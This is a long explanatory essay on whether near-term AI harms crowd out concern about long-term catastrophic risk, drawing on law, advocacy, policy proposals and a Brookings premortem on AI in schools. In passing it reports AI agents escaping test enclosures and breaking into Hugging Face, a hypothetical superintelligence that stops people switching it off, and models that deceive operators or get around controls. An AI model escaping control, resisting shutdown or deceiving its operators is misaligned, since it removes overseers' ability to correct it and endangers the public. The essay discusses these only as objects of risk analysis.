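Present harms may also draw more attention because their victims are identifiable, such as a man whom police arrest because of a faulty face match, whereas the victims of a future catastrophe are only a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, argued that identifiable victims evoke more sympathy than statistical ones and so probably receive too large a share of resources. However, Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated their research and found no such effect, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no support for the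 effect. A vivid story may still influence an editor or a minister, but this research now gives little reason to expect it.

The law also treats the two kinds of danger differently, because a job applicant rejected by biased software may be able to sue, while nobody can sue after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent them. Suing before the harm occurs is also difficult. In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson (2022) points out that regulators can often reduce uncertainty before they act, but a scientific experiment is uncertain by design because its purpose is to go beyond what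 people know.

Weil thinks courts could fix part of this problem by awarding punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $5 million of damage, and a court finds that the same conduct carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $1 billion, so the court could make the developer pay far more than $5 million. The Hugging Face breach might qualify as a near miss if a court accepted the connection. But the method fails for dangers that come without warning, as Weil explains in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute. He makes a good case that the law has a gap, but the gap would exist even without discrimination lawsuits.

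People may also expect future problems to resemble past ones. Price notes that institutions can write checklists for familiar risks, because they have learned from trial and error, but have none for novel risks. A regulator who has spent years on biased hiring software might check the next system for bias and never ask whether it could copy itself. This effect is plausible, and Wiener's unavailability heuristic would help explain it, but neither Wiener nor Price measures it for AI. The *Challenger* disaster doesn't demonstrate it either, because NASA overrode the engineers in order to launch, not because a smaller safety problem had absorbed everyone's attention.

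### Advocates who choose a milder subject

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that people who feared extinction from AI were helping to hide the danger. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out that September. The "it" in the title is a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer adds that the book also relies on two premises it barely argues for.

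Some campaigners would rather talk about job loss, chatbots that help terrorists, or the water that data centres use than about extinction. The book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against this. People notice when a speaker argues for something he thinks is secondary. Officials respond well to frank talk about superintelligence. Measures against deepfakes, or even against bioterrorism, would not stop a company from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to lead the public from familiar problems to the danger of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the other problems are real, but they think society will not stop a race to superintelligence if it doesn't know about it.

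In this version of reverse crowding-out, advocates choose to talk about milder dangers instead of extinction, regardless of how much the public can worry about at once. Some of these milder dangers are not present harms.

Most of the evidence is Soares's own experience. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner where he urged other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was far more worried about self-improving AI wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

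Soares tells a similar story about SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. By his account, the bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, and politicians saw it as ordinary industrial regulation because its supporters had not been explicit about extinction. A friend of his who helped draft the bill thought it was already slightly too controversial. Soares admits that the events fit both explanations.

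He also cites early readers' praise for the book, though he acknowledges that this evidence is partly filtered. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Such endorsements are weak evidence about the public, and no evidence about whether hearing about job loss makes anyone worry less about extinction.

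According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, incrementalists and MIRI each believe that their honest opinion is also better publicity. Incrementalists think moderation keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages.

Reviewers also disagreed about the burden of proof. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and said the book offered thought experiments instead. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thought the case incomplete. Price's low bar is enough to justify studying the danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares want much more than study. *Reason* describes their proposal as effectively outlawing promising AI progress, and it is fair to demand strong evidence for a precaution that would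 sacrifice that much.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July appeal by AI company employees, put the long-term case more cautiously. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and soon had more than 1,200 signatures, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

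Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. By the first evening, 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind had signed, according to a count reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, and some employees who had not signed may not have had time to decide.

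The statement's signatories blame competition, not attention to bias or jobs. They say no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. If that is right, a long-term danger can go unaddressed even when the people responsible think about it constantly.

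Soares welcomed the statement but objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of today's agents breaking out of their enclosures, while signatories might mean future systems that replicate, improve themselves and replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate and defended it, because many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop".

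The breach seems to have drawn attention to the longer-term danger. Altman told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, and one OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events showed a need for more work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws described recent behaviour by AI models as a "warning shot" and called for coordinated pacing to prevent a catastrophe. In these cases a present harm made a later one easier to discuss. But the breach closely resembled the danger people already feared, so a scandal about biased lending might not have had the same effect.

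## The case against choosing between near-term and long-term risk

Some researchers think the dispute over which dangers deserve attention is mistaken. In an article for the Future of Life Institute (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna called the choice between current and future AI safety a "false dichotomy" that distracts people from a goal they share, and wrote that people who care about either one are "natural allies". Others go further and argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" don't separate the dangers into two kinds.

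### How present decisions limit later ones

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two research communities that seemed to have little to do with each other. One worked on problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on risks such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that each community had practical reasons to read the other's work. Policies, collaborations and research directions chosen now could greatly affect what happens later, so anyone worried about advanced AI should care about them. Researchers who study current harms could use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

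The claim about today's decisions is an argument from path dependence, meaning that early choices make some later ones difficult or impossible. *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, a bachelor's thesis (Reddel, 2020), gives the QWERTY keyboard and the permanent seats on the UN Security Council as examples. It also discusses the Pólya urn, a model that shows why early choices matter so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the chance only to about 50.5 per cent.

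A government that sets up an office to inspect AI systems for bias will already have inspectors and legal powers when a more dangerous system appears, which might help it respond. Research methods can carry over too. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, which researchers first applied to social risks and now also apply to existential ones.

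However, path dependence gives people who worry about the long term a reason to care about only some present decisions. For example, a bank can replace a biased credit model next month, which would help people who need loans but might do nothing to make a future superintelligence safer.

Two groups can also care about the same decision but want opposite things. Reddel studied how much AI developers should publish. In his model, which has a bias towards openness, developers eventually publish everything and can't easily go back. He recommends sharing safety techniques but keeping source code and data as closed as possible, which he thinks would suit both communities. It probably wouldn't suit Hanna and Bender, who complained that OpenAI refused to describe the data behind GPT-4.

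### Managing both kinds of risk at once

Large organisations routinely plan for frequent small losses and rare disasters together. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) gives the example of a chemical company that faces spills today and a long-term threat to its whole business from its high carbon emissions. If two executives raised these problems at the same meeting, a competent management team would plan for both.

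Sætra and Danaher suggest that people who disagree about AI should draw up a risk matrix, a chart that places each danger by its likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, they rate bias as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction, and runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. They then apply two principles from professional risk management. Proportionality means that effort should match the level of risk. Alignment, which here does not refer to the goals of AI systems, means that responses to different risks should fit together.

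Taking a risk seriously doesn't always mean acting on it. An organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. The 2023 pause letter called for laboratories to terminate an activity temporarily. A company could accept the warning in the Statement on AI Risk and still tolerate the danger for now. Sætra and Danaher note that transferring a risk is a nice option for a corporation but not for society.

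A matrix would help people find out what they disagree about, but they couldn't use it to determine how likely extinction is, one of the main questions in dispute. Hubinger would place extinction at a very different point on the matrix than the *Noema* essay would. The chemical company also has one management team that can divide one budget, and nobody has that authority over AI research or regulation worldwide.

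Sætra and Danaher accept that scientific, public and regulatory attention may be scarce. They also expect some critics to refuse to help draw a joint chart. Bender has said that people who focus on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, which directly contradicts Krakovna. Gebru and the writer Émile Torres have linked the focus on existential risk to an ideology grounded in eugenics. People who hold these views may think that even taking part concedes too much.

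In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas propose a form of cooperation that requires less trust. They borrow a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without agreeing on why. For example, a civil rights group might support compulsory audits of AI systems to catch discrimination, while a group worried about extinction might support them to catch models that deceive their operators. Sætra and Danaher think such a truce with the harshest critics is possible, though perhaps not likely.

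Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), go further in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, arguing that each kind of danger strengthens the case for regulating AI as a whole. Lawmakers can amend rules against present harms when new threats appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe can bring in money and the support of people who wouldn't campaign against discrimination or for privacy. They warn that meaningful regulation is unlikely to pass if its advocates can't agree on why AI is dangerous.

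Tokson and colleagues' best example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same testers can check whether a model produces abusive text, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Tokson and colleagues also mention legal liability. If a carmaker has to pay for crashes caused by its self-driving software, other developers may test their systems more carefully.

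Later events only partly fit their prediction about political support. According to Jasmine Sun, American anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled agents in the summer of 2026, much as they would have expected. But in Europe, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in 2023 and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, so fear of one danger can create support for a law without ensuring that the law covers the other.

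### Four questions inside one distinction

Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the distinction itself. They argue that people who call an issue "near-term" or "long-term" may be answering any of four questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come immediately or much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the issue well, or is it speculative?
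- **Extremity:** does the issue matter at any scale, or mainly because the harm could be enormous?

Of the four, only capabilities and impacts have much to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as motives, since some researchers prefer problems they can study directly and others prefer the ones with the highest stakes. They treat all four as scales, so an issue can fall in the middle.

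Job loss can be near-term on some of these dimensions and long-term on others. Suppose a publisher replaces 20 translators with an AI system already on sale. Then suppose employers in many other trades do the same and stop hiring beginners, and for the next 30 years the income those workers would have earned goes to a few companies.

| Dimension | One publisher replaces 20 translators | Many trades stop hiring beginners for 30 years |
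|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Near-term: an existing system does the work | Near-term: existing systems might be cheap and good enough |
| Impacts | Near-term: the translators lose their wages this year | Long-term: their grandchildren may still be poorer |
| Certainty | Near-term: anyone can count the redundancies | Long-term: nobody knows whether new kinds of work will appear |
| Extremity | Near-term: 20 households lose income | Long-term: whole countries could become much more unequal |

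The entries about capabilities and certainty in the right-hand column follow Tokson and colleagues, who point out that employers may find AI more cost-effective than people in many occupations even if it never reaches human ability. They add that earlier technologies eventually created new tasks for the workers they displaced, but nothing guarantees that AI will. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how unemployment, algorithmic bias and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality.

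One person could call the 30-year case near-term because the technology already exists, and another could call it long-term because the damage lasts for decades. Both would be right, so they could not resolve an argument about whether "near-term" risks deserve more money.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not about to arrive, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was therefore wrong to call it an existential threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed it would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who describe this exchange, think the two sides really disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and likely to achieve anything.

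The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can also hide gaps in research. Prunkl and Whittlestone charted several institutes by the AI capabilities and impacts they studied. On their chart, the AI Now Institute studied the immediate effects of current systems, while the Centre for the Governance of AI mostly studied effects further in the future, from systems at many levels of ability. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work among the longer-lasting effects of current and fairly near systems. They thought other researchers had neglected this area, which also includes the 30-year case.

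Clearer terms don't resolve the underlying disagreement. The dangers with the most extreme consequences are often the least certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide. People also disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether they owe more to people alive today than to future generations. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first may choose to study discrimination even when "long-term" is clearly defined.

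### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Even extinction may not be an entirely long-term risk. Kasirzadeh calls the risk of a single catastrophic event "decisive" and the risk of a gradual collapse "accumulative". The two risks differ in where they start and how they spread and grow.

The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to acquire more computing power, which would help it plan how to acquire still more. Because so much of the world's infrastructure is connected, one system could soon affect all of it, and little would stop it.

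An accumulative catastrophe would start with many AI systems, none of which could destroy civilisation alone. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible and criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society less weakened by the earlier harms might have recovered from the same blackout.

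If this could happen, a simple choice between present harms and existential risk no longer makes sense. A law against mass surveillance might also make civilisation less likely to collapse, and someone who ignored disinformation to concentrate on extinction would be ignoring one of its possible causes. But Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. A wrongful arrest would be an injustice even if it didn't affect civilisation's survival.

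She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence of how fast a crisis can spread, but much weaker evidence that a crisis could be irreversible, because most economies and governments recovered.

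Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh accepts that the problem is complex but replies that better monitoring could reveal when society is approaching a dangerous threshold. She leaves the method for finding those thresholds to later research. Until someone develops one, it will be hard to say which present harms matter for survival, or what evidence would prove the hypothesis wrong.

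The two routes also call for different kinds of government action. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe with central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI. For an accumulative catastrophe, she recommends a network of regulators in different sectors who share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She wants governments to do both and researchers to give the two routes equal attention. Governments and funders would still have to decide how to divide their effort, but between the two routes rather than between near-term and long-term risk.

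### Two camps that don't describe everyone

The labels fit people about as poorly as they fit dangers. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023, revised 2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment, to argue against them. The stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about bias and inequality, traces these problems to society and dismisses recent progress in AI as hype. The stereotypical Alignment researcher cares about extinction, sees it as a technical problem and accepts inflated claims about AI.

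People combine views from the supposed near-term and long-term camps. Bristow and colleagues list many questions on which opinions vary, including whether open release of models will be dangerous and whether a global race to build AI exists. Computer security specialists, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance faster don't fit well into either camp. Members of both camps tend to want stronger regulation and to doubt that companies take responsibility seriously. They also seem to share a worry about path dependence, meaning that flaws people build into AI now will be harder to remove later.

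Bristow and colleagues point out that the labels are also unfair. Calling discrimination a "near-term" risk can make the people who study it sound short-sighted, although it will last for the foreseeable future. The label "long-term" can flatter people who worry about losing control of AI, even though that could cause serious harm within a decade. The breaches of 2026 have since confirmed, on a modest scale, that such harm can come soon.

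Alignment and Ethics researchers disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI agents are, and they often have different values. Alignment research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics research gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. The two groups also disagree about how much they compete for the same resources. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing this with evidence, which seems more useful than asking both groups to be polite.

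Because they didn't survey researchers, they can't say how many people match either stereotype. They believe only a minority oppose attempts to bridge the divide, but offer no count. They also withheld some references and the names of people who advised them because they considered the subject so sensitive. Some members of the two camps are hostile to each other, even though the camps themselves may be a caricature.

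### Shared rules and separate budgets

The case against choosing between near-term and long-term risk is most convincing when people are writing rules, because one rule can address both. Suppose a country requires companies to report serious AI failures. A single register could record both a benefits system that wrongly stopped payments and an AI agent that escaped from a test. Investigators might find that both companies had ignored similar warnings from their own staff.

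Even then, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as serious. If companies had to report only failures that killed someone or cost more than $10 million, the register would miss most wrongly stopped payments. If they had to report every wrong decision, officials might overlook the one report of an escaped agent among thousands of routine entries.

Audits raise the same problem with staff time. Suppose one inspector can check a hiring program for bias in two weeks, but testing whether an advanced model can get around its controls takes five inspectors ten weeks. That test uses 50 weeks of work, enough for 25 bias audits. Both concerns might have helped pass the law that created the inspectorate, but its director still has to decide how to divide the inspectors' time between them.

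Dividing the work among different organisations would help address both kinds of risk. A 2023 article on the legal site Just Security argued that different groups are best placed to deal with AI's short-term and long-term risks. For example, an equality regulator may know how to recognise discrimination, while a security agency may know how to test whether a model can break into a network. Each could focus on its speciality, but if the same government funds both, a minister still has to decide how much each receives.

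AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks are serious, yet it concentrates its own work on the present and near future (*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, 2025). An organisation can reject the choice between near-term and long-term risk in principle and still have to make it when deciding what its staff will work on.

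## How educators ask what could go wrong

Some educators regret how little thought they gave to the dangers of social media before bringing it into their classrooms. Mishra (2026) writes in *An AI Premortem* that he and his colleagues concentrated on how to use social media in lessons. He never considered that it might worsen political polarisation or harm vulnerable people's mental health. When chatbots such as ChatGPT reached schools, he joined a task force that hoped to identify their dangers earlier.

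The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, launched the task force in September 2024 and published its report in January 2026. The task force studied generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. Its members asked how AI might fail children and what people could do now to prevent it, without first choosing between near-term and long-term risk.

Brookings' *The world needs a ‘premortem’ on generative AI* (2024), the essay that announced the project, compared AI with the smartphone. Some parents and teachers worried about distraction when the iPhone appeared in 2007, but excitement about a cheap pocket computer overshadowed their concerns. Much of the discussion about phones in schools is now about harm. The essay also pointed out that inventors are poor at predicting such effects. Thomas Edison expected electricity to free women from housework and did not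 foresee that electric homes would bring new chores, such as vacuuming.

### Imagining that AI has failed by 2035

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem among managers in 2007, and software and product developers now commonly use it. In Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success*, the organisers describe four steps:

1. A team assumes that it is 2035 and that its project has failed.
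2. Members suggest causes of the failure and discuss how each could have come about.
3. They group the causes into categories.
4. They work backwards to the present, pick out the most serious risks and decide what to do about them now.

Suppose a school district plans to give every pupil an AI tutor. Its teachers imagine that the tutor has failed by 2035 and suggest why. One says that pupils stopped writing their own first drafts. Another says that teachers stopped reading the drafts because the tutor was marking them. A third says that the supplier doubled its price once the schools depended on it. The group puts the first two under "learning" and the third under "money". It judges the loss of writing practice the most serious, so the district requires pupils to write first drafts in class before anyone switches the tutor on.

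A premortem is meant to reduce two biases. People who share a goal tend to overestimate their chances of success and dismiss evidence that they might fail. They also tend to say what they think the group wants to hear, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Brookings thinks this second bias is especially common in technology projects, where enthusiasm for the benefits often overshadows criticism. In a premortem, nobody can dismiss a worry as impossible, because everyone starts by assuming that the project failed. A junior teacher who doubts the AI tutor can say so without seeming disloyal.

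Brookings admits that premortems have limits. AI changes quickly, and people easily assume that whatever hasn't happened yet can't happen. When they can't imagine what might go wrong, they rely on past experience and expect new problems to resemble old ones. Educators tend to be optimistic about new tools, which makes failure hard for them to picture. Even after a good premortem, governments and schools may choose to do nothing.

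Past experience with phones and social media may have shaped this project in particular. The organisers began with those technologies, and several of the dangers they later reported, such as loneliness and addictive design, are ones people already associate with phones. AI may repeat those problems, or the comparison may have made them easier to think of.

A premortem also can't show how likely a failure is, because people can think of reasons for a project's failure or success, whichever they are told to assume. The exercise produces a list of dangers to investigate. The task force needed other evidence to judge whether AI does children more harm than good.

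### 505 people in 50 countries

The premortem exercises began in December 2024. According to the Brookings timeline, the task force then spent January to October 2025 on interviews, focus groups and consultations with students, teachers, parents, education leaders, technology developers and others. It also reviewed more than 400 articles and studies. A Delphi panel of experts met between June and August. The study covered children and young people under 18.

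Brookings reports 505 participants from 50 countries. Its Chinese-language summary, *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), links that total to the interviews, focus groups and consultations. In slides presented later, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues list more than 226 interviewees, 71 experts in focus groups, 232 people consulted and 21 members of the Delphi panel. These add up to at least 550, or 529 without the Delphi panel. Some people may have taken part in more than one activity, which would explain the gap, but Burns and colleagues don't account for it.

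The gap is too small to change the findings much. A bigger limitation is that 505 people in 50 countries is about ten per country, far too few to represent the parents or teachers of any of them. Long interviews are still useful because a teacher can describe a danger that a pollster hasn't thought to ask about.

### Weaker thinking, relationships and trust

Burns and colleagues sort the dangers into six groups: harm to cognitive development, harm to social and emotional development, loss of trust, threats to safety, dependence on AI, and inequality. Students, parents and teachers were most concerned about harm to cognitive development.

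*What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*, by the newsletter writer fitzyhistory (2026), gives figures from a chart in the full report. Weakened thinking was considered the main risk by 65 per cent of students, 46 per cent of parents and 44 per cent of teachers, but only 18 per cent of experts. Experts were more concerned about safety, at 27 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of teachers and 3 per cent of parents.

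The chart covers only 117 teachers, 72 experts, 68 students and 41 parents, according to Burns and colleagues. It isn't clear whether the percentages count people or the concerns they raised, because fitzyhistory describes them both ways. If they count people, the figure for students represents about 44 of them. The difference between students and parents could easily be chance, but the difference between students and experts is much larger and probably reflects a real disagreement among the people Brookings spoke to.

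According to fitzyhistory, the figures show that students know they are taking shortcuts and what they lose by doing so. That may be true of many students, but a teenager who tells an adult researcher that AI makes people stop thinking could also be repeating what adults say, and a premortem is supposed to reduce that kind of bias.

The main threat to thinking is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands* attributes this partly to AI and partly to schools. AI gives students better grades for little effort, and schools already encourage them to treat assignments as something to exchange for grades. One student told the researchers, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain."

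Relying on a chatbot for schoolwork can make a student more reliant on it. Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to write her essay on the causes of the First World War. She gets a good grade, but she hasn't practised choosing evidence or building an argument. Her next essay is harder than it would have been, so she has more reason to use the chatbot again. She has also learned less history, so she is less likely to notice when the chatbot makes something up.

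Adults who use the same chatbot at work face less of this danger. In a passage that fitzyhistory quotes, the report points out that professionals mostly use AI to speed up tasks they have already mastered. Students are still learning the skills they need to check its answers.

Relationships are the second concern. Some chatbots act as companions and offer users constant approval. Brookings worries that children who confide in them will become emotionally dependent and have less practice with real friendships, in which people disagree and sometimes let each other down. One parent feared that a son might come to trust an AI platform more than his family with his personal doubts. Burns and colleagues cite the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that one in three American teenagers liked talking to an AI friend at least as much as talking to a person.

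Each of a teenager's conversations with a chatbot may look harmless on its own, as with the sympathetic assistant Li and colleagues imagined, so a survey that asked teenagers whether a chatbot had ever harmed them would probably miss much of the damage.

AI can also damage trust between teachers and students, even if they never discuss it. Many teachers doubt that their students wrote the work they hand in, and students increasingly wonder whether teachers write their own materials and feedback. A student who worked hard on an essay may resent being suspected, and may put less effort into the next one if a machine seems to be grading it. Brookings warns that some students may even ask why they need teachers or classmates when a chatbot can answer immediately.

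The other three groups of risks concern safety, dependence and inequality. Threats to safety include data breaches, surveillance, sexualised content and bias. Burns and colleagues illustrate bias with two requests for feedback on an essay, one for a seventh-grader who listens to rap and one for a seventh-grader who listens to classical music. Dependence means that students lose the habit of deciding things for themselves. Brookings suspects that inequality will grow because privileged students will tend to use AI to improve their own work, while disadvantaged students will more often use it to replace their own thinking. It bases this on how the two groups of students have used earlier technologies, so the pattern may not hold for AI.

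Participants also described benefits. AI can plan lessons, adapt texts for pupils with disabilities, and explain a subject to a child whose school has no teacher for it. According to fitzyhistory, the report cites a British study in which teachers who used ChatGPT spent 31 per cent less time planning lessons. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban has banned girls from education beyond primary school, a school uses AI to digitise its curriculum and teaches over WhatsApp. Some of these isolated girls and young women use chatbots as tutors and for emotional support.

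### Whether the risks outweigh the benefits

Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* concludes that at present "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits". Its main reason is that the risks differ in kind from the benefits, because they threaten abilities that children need before they can gain anything from AI. For example, an excellent AI exercise may be of little use to a class that no longer trusts its teacher.

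This is a good reason to take the risks seriously, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits. That depends on how many children suffer serious harm and how much the others gain. If a good AI tutor helped 95 pupils in 100 but the other five relied on it so much that their education suffered, a school might keep the tutor and give those five extra help. If the numbers were reversed, it should probably get rid of the tutor. Brookings doesn't have those numbers. It acknowledges that rigorous long-term studies of students are still scarce and calls its findings the start of a conversation.

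William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), a research centre at the same university. In the abstract, Penuel (2026, *NEPC Review*) praises the report's breadth but says that it doesn't systematically weigh its evidence. According to NEPC's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), Penuel objects that Brookings did not distinguish evidence by quality or type, so readers could draw very different conclusions from it.

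The objection matters because different kinds of evidence can seem to support the same claim. Suppose a teacher says that her class can no longer finish a book. A survey finds that most of 200 students think AI makes them lazy. In an experiment, researchers give a chatbot to half of 2,000 pupils, chosen at random, and a year later those pupils write worse essays than the rest. All three would fit under the heading "weaker thinking", but only the experiment could show that the chatbot caused the decline. The teacher's class might have stopped reading because of phones, or because the school cut its library hours.

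Strong evidence of this kind was scarce when Brookings did its research. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI in education up to the end of secondary school. Discussing the findings in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A*, co-author Chris Agnew said that there was very little research on the youngest children, and that until recently there had been no high-quality causal research on how American schoolchildren use AI. Brookings could hardly have based its conclusion on experiments, but it could have told readers which of its claims rested on experiments and which on interviews.

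Some of its best evidence concerns an older technology, 3G mobile internet. The Chinese-language summary cites a working paper by Jain and Stemper on the spread of 3G from 2000 to 2018, which used data on 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. As 3G arrived, students' scores in maths, reading and science fell significantly, and so did their sense of belonging. This gives good reason to doubt that a popular technology will automatically help children learn. But 3G gave teenagers access to social media and games, and a well-designed AI tutor might affect them quite differently.

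Teachers' observations are consistent with the report. *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI*, from the newsletter sendfull, describes an Anthropic study of 81,000 people in which educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than average to report seeing "cognitive atrophy" first-hand. Anthropic's definition included lost skills, intellectual passivity and students who bypass learning. Critics have questioned the study's methods, and educators might report more cognitive atrophy because they spend their days watching people learn. The finding still suggests that many teachers see something that worries them, whatever its cause.

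Press coverage made the conclusion sound more certain. Fortune (2026) reported that AI was causing a "great unwiring" of students' brains and quoted a teacher saying, "Students can't reason. They can't think." A teacher can see that a class is struggling but can't observe changes in students' brains. Without studies that follow the same children for years, nobody can say whether the damage is permanent or most students would recover after a term of writing their own essays.

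The report describes British teachers who saved planning time with AI and Afghan girls taught over WhatsApp. Both are counterexamples to the claim fitzyhistory made after reading it, that AI's benefits in education remain theoretical while its harms are concrete. Saving a teacher time does not prove that students learned more, but it is at least as well documented as many of the harms.

Penuel also complained that the report gives decision-makers little help in choosing among its 12 recommendations or working out who should carry them out. A separate Brookings (2026) guide, also called *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, has a "who can take action" entry for the recommendation on changing what pupils do in school. This partly answers the complaint about responsibility, but it doesn't help a school with money for only one recommendation work out which would do the most good.

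Brookings asks each organisation to advance at least one recommendation over the next three years. This seems far too slow to fitzyhistory because the technology changes so quickly. It also seems slow given the harm Brookings describes, since a child who is 12 now will be 15 by then. But schools have changed little for more than a century, and a modest request may be more likely to succeed than an ambitious one.

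### Long-term harm without runaway AI

None of the six groups of risks concerns human extinction or AI systems that escape human control. The closest is dependence, in which individual students gradually give up their own judgement.

Brookings asked about dangers to children's education, which explains much of this. A teacher who privately feared superintelligence had little reason to bring it up. The interviews also ended months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They therefore don't show that these teachers and parents think loss of control is unlikely, or that worry about homework has stopped them thinking about it. Finding that out would require a broader question, such as how AI might have damaged society by 2035.

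Many of the harms they described are long-term in another sense, because their effects could last for decades. A child who grows up unable to follow a long argument, for example, may later have difficulty at work and as a voter. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales, this danger is near-term in capabilities, because existing chatbots could cause it, and long-term in impacts. It is also uncertain, because nobody has yet studied a generation that grew up with chatbots.

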